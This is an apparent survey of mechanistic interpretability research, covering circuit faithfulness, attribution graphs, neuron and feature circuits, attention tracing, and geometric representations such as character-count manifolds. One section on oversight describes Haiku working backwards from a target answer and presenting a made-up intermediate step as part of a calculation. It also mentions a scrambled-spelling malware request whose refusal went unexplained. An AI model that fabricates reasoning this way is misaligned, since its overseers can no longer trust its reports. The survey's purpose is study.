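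Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions, along which a head uses the keys and values of earlier tokens. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The new circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the old ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions must keep a chosen edge at every position, including those where it has no effect.

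Prompts of different lengths need another step, since the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans that play the same role across prompts, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose the spans. Without information about which tokens affected the answer, Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span, while the human division separated the first two digits from the last two. The coarser division produced less faithful circuits when the circuits were small.

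The method still pools signed scores by adding them within each span and averaging them over prompts, so opposite effects can cancel. The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate analyses unless the researcher puts both names in one span, which mixes their signals.

The team also looked for the source of a gender bias in Llama-3-8B. They used sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many", where the model wrongly takes "she" to mean the nurse. Small circuits often answered these prompts correctly, while larger ones increasingly reproduced the model's mistake. A small circuit can therefore be more accurate than the model but still explain the model's behavior poorly.

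### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Even a circuit with well-separated parts may not be the only one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by which name came first. This suggests that the model has no single indirect-object circuit, but it does not establish that the model has two mechanisms.

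*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a case in which circuits looked specialised but were not. In its copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. Each of four conditions drew its words from a different frequency band in the models' training data, from rare to common, while a control condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The team extracted circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) using three samples of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

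Their extraction method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. The resulting circuits depended on word frequency in several ways:

- Circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands in all five models. In the largest, the shared edges made up 38.5% of all the edges in a same-band pair, compared with 36.6% for different bands.
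- In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words.
- In the largest model, rare-word circuits were 92.1% accurate on common words, but common-word circuits were only 71.7% accurate on rare words.

The difference in accuracy between rare-word and common-word circuits probably reflects their size rather than a difference in how the models process the words, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Of the edges found in a single condition, only about 1% appeared in all three samples. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

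The team also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is the strongest evidence for a shared computation because it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC kept.

In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues added band-specific edges to the core of edges found in all five conditions, and compared the gains in accuracy:

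transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band

The result was between 81% and 97%, so the added edges helped other bands almost as much as their own. This evidence seems weaker than the percentages suggest, because the added edges probably included some that several bands share, which should help other bands too. The gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, but the team reports elsewhere that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing.

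### Keeping chosen edges or chosen components

How faithful a circuit looks also depends on which edges a researcher leaves intact during the test. An edge-level test keeps only the chosen edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen edge. Suppose a circuit contains one edge from each of ten components, and each component has 20 outgoing edges. The edge-level test keeps 10 edges and the source-level test keeps 200.

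Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the core shared by all five conditions. The core's accuracy was higher in the source-level test than in the edge-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where its edge-level accuracy was about 12%. The core is an extreme case because it leaves out so much. In the four larger models, the full circuits averaged 88 to 96% accuracy in the edge-level test, so a more permissive test could have raised those averages by at most about 12 points.

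*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues describe the indirect-object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads outside it. Some of the circuit's score, 87% of the model's logit difference, may therefore come from connections that are not part of the proposed explanation.

The edge-level test is stricter, but not every difference between edge maps is meaningful. When a model has several routes to the same result, ACDC keeps some and discards others, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times, keeping the edges that recur in most runs, and testing circuits on each other's inputs before calling them different mechanisms.

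### Whether the tests could have found a real difference

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the method could have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word that appeared earlier or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating feedforward blocks did the reverse.

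The team then ran the same circuit analysis on those six models. On average, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. The control does not show that the method would find subtler divisions, which pretrained models might contain.

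A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well between bands, with efficiencies of 94 to 99%. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the advantage in transfer was reversed in four of the five models. The link between rare words and larger circuits may therefore be specific to the copying task.

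Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their claim to one model family, two tasks and differences in word frequency. They did not look for specialisation among the features inside a component. They also found that the models' predictions settled on the final answer in later layers when the words were rare, although the circuits remained interchangeable.

Their circuits also pool token positions, a practice Haklay and colleagues criticise. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, a pooled circuit keeps that edge everywhere and appears to transfer perfectly. In a partial check, the distribution of importance over positions differed slightly more between bands than between repeated samples, by 0.002 to 0.006 in cosine similarity, so a position-aware search could still find some specialisation. The exchange of activations at the final position makes a large difference there unlikely,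 but different routes at earlier tokens could still lead to the same final state.

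## Two-step reasoning traced in neurons and in learned features

Bayat Makou and colleagues built their circuits out of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks. A feedforward block contains thousands of MLP neurons, so such a circuit can show that a block matters but not what it contributed. To follow the steps of a computation, researchers need smaller units, and they disagree about whether to use the model's own neurons or features learned by a second network.

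Researchers have studied the same example of two-step reasoning in both neurons and learned features. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model answers "Austin" without mentioning Texas. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the missing step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. It used a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

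The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder stands in for a single block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output y of that layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ l

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training lowers the sum of the error in ŷ and a penalty on active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

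For each prompt, the researchers add the missing part back in as "error nodes", so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning the weights that determine how much each head takes from each token position. They do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes s:

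A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier node, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths from it to the later node. An attribution graph is the network of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens to the candidate answers.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from Texas features, 1.2 from features that promote naming a capital, 0.5 directly from Dallas features and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, and half of that comes through the Texas features. The 0.3 from the error node remains unexplained, because an error node has no inputs to trace.

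A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. In the Dallas graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a more direct shortcut.

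The graph also contained a late feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" when the model is likely to output it. It resembles head 10.7 in GPT-2, which suppresses names the model is already predicting, though Lindsey and colleagues are unsure what the feature is for.

### Replacing Texas with California

An attribution graph describes the rebuilt model, which could reach the same answer as the original model through a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested each group of features in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

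They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Texas features shows that later steps depend on them. Swapping in the California features also shows that those steps look up the capital of whichever state is represented, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento.

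These tests confirm the order of the steps better than the details of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change whole groups of features at once and use the layer where the change has the largest effect. In a broader check, they made the same change in the rebuilt model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

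### Why unspoken steps matter for oversight

Someone who supervises a model usually sees only what it writes. A hidden step through Texas is harmless, but a model's hidden steps could also include one such as "this user can't check the answer." Asking the model to write out its reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, and presented that result as a step in a calculation.

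Attribution graphs can sometimes expose such steps, but they are far from dependable for auditing a model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that finding nothing worrying would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed a problem. Null results in the fMRI studies of face identity were weak evidence for the same reason.

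### The same steps in ordinary neurons

Training 30 million features takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually justify it on the grounds that MLP neurons are too polysemantic to form compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They began with subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or choose the right verb after a longer phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars".

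They judged each circuit C by its faithfulness, the measure that Cheng and colleagues used for refusal vectors, and by its completeness, which puts the rest of the model, C̄, into the same formula:

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average difference in logit between the right and wrong verb. Its value is m(M) when the model runs normally, m(∅) when all candidate units are set to their average activations, and m(C̄) when only the units inside the circuit are set to their averages. Faithfulness replaces m(C̄) with m(C), the value when only the candidate units outside the circuit are set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

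Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that scores 4 alone has a faithfulness of 1. If the rest of the model still scores 3, the completeness is 0.75, so the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but other units can largely produce it too. The backup heads in GPT-2 could cause this pattern.

Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to measure them before the MLP block's down-projection, the matrix that multiplies the vector of neuron activations h to give the block's output W_down h. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that output. If only one neuron is active, with activation 2, and it writes the vector (1, −1, 0.5, 1), the output is (2, −2, 1, 2). Describing that output takes four coordinates but only one neuron. Circuits of neurons measured before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.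 Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons than with output coordinates.

The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's importance. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's activation in steps between its values on two prompts, such as "The parent" and "The parents", and averages the gradient of m over the steps. The results can be noisy, and Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes through the model for each estimate. A method called RelP needs one:

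RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the neuron's activations on the two prompts. RelP takes the gradient in a version of the model whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their current values. The function used in Llama's MLP blocks, SiLU(z) = z σ(z), shows why this can help. Its minimum is at z = −1.28, where the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient would assign no importance to z even though the function's value there is −0.28. If σ(z) is frozen at 0.22, the slope becomes 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the full −0.28.

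With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits needed matched the SAE feature circuits in size. Arora and colleagues ran these final tests on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the frozen version being accurate.

But the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test, as defined, ablates only the kind of unit under study, so the attention heads keep working and can still carry the subject's number to the verb. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When the team pruned the edges between the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep roughly 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

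For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written. The 23 fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital and saying "Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a different kind of unit. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons.

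Changing the neurons' activations is a better test. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Changing any of the six groups except the "state" group changed the top answer, and the "state" group had no such effect at any strength the team tried. In most of 50 similar questions, changing just one neuron from the group for naming a capital switched the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". These experiments scaled neurons that were already active, so they are less specific than the swap from Texas to California.

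### Readable features and exact neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error, and researchers can study them at any point in training without fitting a new dictionary. Features leave some of the computation, and sometimes most of it, in error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't tell from the graph why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to get around a model's training have good reason to write unusual prompts.

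Features can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, one concept becomes many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features narrower still. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, which can leave a general feature that covers American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Splitting can also break up a concept that the model represents as a continuous curve. Grouping features by hand partly fixes these problems, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement.

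A cross-layer transcoder can oversimplify a model's computation. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The resulting graph was much easier to read, but it left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

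The main argument for features is that people can understand them more easily than neurons. Arora's results don't refute this, because a circuit can be small and still hard to read. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three that promote "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

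Ameisen and colleagues compared features with neurons and found that features were more interpretable and explained more of the model. But they tested neurons by setting all activations below a threshold to zero, which discards many weak contributions. Arora and colleagues point out that the fairer comparison would keep the same tracing method and replace features with neurons. Their comparison used SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't settle the question either. For now, it seems sensible to try neurons first, since they need no training, and to use features only if they show a clear benefit.

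### Locating variables that researchers already know

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), offers a broader comparison of how well different units isolate a variable that a model might use. When a model adds two numbers, for example, the variable could be whether to carry a one. For 17 + 25, a model that carries should answer 42. If researchers replace the variable's value with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

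The table gives scores for three variables in Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Units that the researchers swap | Country of a city | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from a supervised search | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 48 | 53 | 37 |
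| The whole vector | 47 | 46 | 35 |

The supervised search, distributed alignment search, did best. It learns new directions from examples of which swaps should change the answer. SAE features did no better than the vector's raw coordinates, even when a trained selection method chose the most useful of each. Mueller and colleagues mostly used coordinates of the residual stream, so the benchmark doesn't test the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used.

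As in the tests of SAE probes, the researchers already know which variable they are looking for, but the model may not use it. The low scores for carrying could mean that the models don't carry. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for a sum's last digit and its approximate size.

The benchmark also compares methods for finding circuits, and its scoring addresses a problem that came up with GPT-2, where a circuit without the negative heads looked deceptively accurate. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues use two scores, each taken over all sizes from 0 to 1:

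performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The first rewards circuits that do the task well, and the second rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. The two can differ a great deal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. One existing method had a performance ratio of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, meaning that its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, presumably because they left out components that suppress that name.

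In the same competition, one team beat the supervised search by adding nonlinear functions. The score for a city's country in Llama rose from 58 to 70, but the score for carrying did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search may create the variable it is supposed to find. For example, a nonlinear function could learn to compute "France" from a vector that contains the name "Lyon", even if the model never does so at that point. More evidence is needed that the new methods find variables the model uses.

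### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs of features and of neurons both hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out part of what an attention head does. Anthropic divides a head's work between the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves, and the QK circuit, which determines which positions it takes that information from. The graphs trace the information moved through the OV circuit but don't show how the QK circuit determines those positions.

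This does little harm for the Dallas question, but it hides the main step for other prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. Before the model turns them into a pattern, a head's attention scores depend on the residual stream at two positions, the one that is looking (q) and the one it might look at (k):

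score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

If each vector is approximately a sum of SAE features, with activations a_i and b_j and directions u_i and v_j, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score ≈ Σ a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

The attention score also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend from one position to another. With 200 active features at each position, one score has 40,000 pairs, so researchers look only at the strongest.

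In the Sally example, the strongest pairs showed that the heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", only in these heads' score calculations, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common aunts' names instead. They had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' patterns fixed, probably because later heads otherwise compensated, as in GPT-2.

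A question about bananas shows more clearly what the earlier graphs missed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it recalls the right colour and compares. Similar features on the word "banana" fed both answers, and the main difference was which heads carried them. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did so when it didn't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The earlier graphs added up the contributions of all heads, so they didn't show which heads carried the features.

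The extended graphs also have drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, which makes the path through each MLP block harder to interpret. The method also explains a head's score for each position separately, while the final attention pattern depends on how the scores compare across positions. In a multiple-choice question, the team showed that heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid most of how the model identified the correct option.

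In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few small subspaces that the two sides of an attention score share. They find that scores are high when features on both sides line up within one of these subspaces. If this method works widely, a handful of subspaces could replace a long list of feature pairs.

### Training models with fewer connections

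Researchers can train a model whose own units are easier to read, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

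One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses one MLP neuron that detects either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to predict the matching closing mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It includes why the head attends to the opening mark, which a graph with fixed attention patterns would omit.

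Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one bracket in 10, so the model should confuse long nested lists with short flat ones. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on longer lists, and the model did start to close nested lists with too few brackets.

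This approach is unlikely to replace the other two soon. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it could bring back the reconstruction errors that sparse training was meant to avoid.

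## Counting characters: a structure that single features break up

The circuit for quotation marks in Gao's sparse model was easy to read because one neuron detected a mark and another indicated which kind. A model can also spread a quantity over several units, none of which gives its value alone. One such quantity is the number of characters so far in a line of text, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

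### What a line break requires

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model must predict a newline when the next word won't fit. Its input is tokens without character counts, and it has to infer the width from earlier lines. In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum." with the space before it, needs 10. Haiku correctly predicts a newline.

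The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku placed newlines correctly with high probability. An attribution graph suggested that the model counts the characters in the line, compares the count with the width to find how many remain, and compares that number with the length of the next word.

### The week as a circle

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, just as a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line. One number gives a position on a curve, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

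Language models place the days of the week roughly on a circle. In an idealised version, day k (with Monday as 0) has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Friday at (−0.90, −0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next one, so a single linear operation represents "tomorrow". In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found a ring like this in Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around it changed the model's probabilities for the names of days.

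### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them. They therefore don't lie along one direction, even though a linear probe on the residual stream predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985).

The team also had a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten features tracked the count. Each was active over one stretch of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the stretches were wider further along the line. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them. Together the ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. As with the line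 attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, the structure is visible only across many units.

A curve winding through six dimensions keeps the vectors for 150 counts at similar lengths and still separates nearby counts. On a straight line, if neighbouring counts had to be a fixed distance apart to stand out from noise, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

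Two interventions showed that Haiku uses this part of its activations. Ablating the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a newline. The researchers then changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the activation, and μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made the swap at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

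In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B, where three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages. They fine-tuned the model to bring this curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied just the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The fine-tuning must have changed something else that matters, so the helix is part of the mechanism but not all of it.

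### Turning one curve against another

Newline tokens carry the width of the line they end, on a curve like the one for the count. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. A simplified version with invented numbers puts count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and width k at 2k degrees. If a head turns the counts forward by 2ε degrees before comparing them with the widths, its attention score is

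score = cos(2(k − i − ε)°)

With ε = 5, the score peaks when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 150 characters wide. This would not happen if the counts lay along a straight line, because the score would then be proportional to i × k. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would score 2,250, and a count of 60 in a 150-character line would score 9,000, even though 90 characters remain in that line.

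One boundary head isn't enough to separate all the values that matter. The first one Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curves by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values that matter. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum traces a curve in two dimensions. The model computes the character count in a similar way. The outputs of five heads in the first layer, each nearly along a line, add up to a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers raise this to 0.97. Studying the heads separately would reveal several crude estimates but not the curve they form together.

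In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word at nearly right angles to each other. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91, so it accounts for a large part of the decision but probably not all of it.

Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, the insertion drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character insertions, most disrupted the prediction only moderately, and the few that disrupted it a lot were mostly code symbols or delimiters. I think this supports the mechanism more strongly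 than the ablation does, because the team chose "@@" based on what the heads do in other text.

### The price of many small pieces

The ten features describe the count correctly but divide it into parts. If another ten features cover the width, a boundary head's score involves 100 pairs of features, while the geometric description needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this difference a "complexity tax".

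The circle shows how the number of features can grow. If only one feature can be active at a time, describing every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 32 features, and halving the error takes 63. If two can be active together, three features describe the circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version. For a concept that fills d dimensions, with at most k features active and k less than d, the number of features needed is at least

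N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the vectors, ε is the allowed error and C is a constant. The proof assumes that the concept's values fill a patch of all d dimensions. A thin curve is less demanding, which may be why ten features suffice for the count. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, though a few split further by line width.

Other dictionaries divide curves less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each curve was spread over more features than its dimensions required, with partly redundant overlaps. They argue that this helps explain why steering with one feature is often unreliable. On the idealised week, for example, adding Tuesday's vector to Friday's gives (−0.28, 0.35). That point is well inside the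 circle, in a direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, and doesn't represent any day.

### Addition as a table of answers

Splitting a computation into features can also misdescribe how the model does it. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that transcoders broke addition into features for individual sums, such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where 5 is the last digit of the answer. This describes the model as looking up each answer in a table, which would need 100 entries for the last digits alone.

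A model could instead place each digit on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and add the angles. Six is at 216 degrees and nine at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of five. The same rule covers all 100 pairs. The table and the circle both give the right last digit, but only the circle explains why the model could handle a pair it had rarely seen. Lindsey and colleagues consider the table accurate in a sense but inefficient, and say it misses structure that other studies have found. Their proposed replacement for transcoders learns whole linear transformations, each active on few inputs. It reproduced the original block more accurately with the same amount of computation, but they found individual transformations hard to interpret.

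A visible shape can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B places the months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. The addition relies on 28 MLP neurons in one layer. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and they work with circles of period 2, 5 and 10, not 12. When the researchers patched the activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually gave the number they had predicted, sometimes with 100 added, and never gave a month.

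### Finding a curve without knowing the variable

Gurnee and colleagues had to sort tokens by character count to draw the curve for that count. One objection is that this works only if researchers already know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues largely accept this, saying that the approach is hard to apply to concepts without a clear scale.

Their reply is that they found the variable through features, which don't require labeled data. They had first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The features were also hard to interpret, and dozens seemed to be vaguely about newlines until the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes the same difficulty in other models, where automatically written labels often missed the features' role in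 counting.

Several methods from 2026 look for whole shapes without labels. Bhalla and colleagues group SAE features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly features i and j occur together or exclude each other. Exclusion matters because features for cold and hot weather may belong to one temperature curve but are rarely active at once. The method recovered known structures for temperature and colour in Llama, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

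Block-sparse featurizers resemble SAEs but switch whole blocks of directions on or off together, so the groups are built in from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports that most concepts found in an image model had two to four dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on artificial data with 128 known shapes. The best-matching block recovered a shape with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a single SAE feature and up to 0.65 for SAE features grouped afterwards. Some shapes still split across two blocks, even with settings chosen to suit the data.

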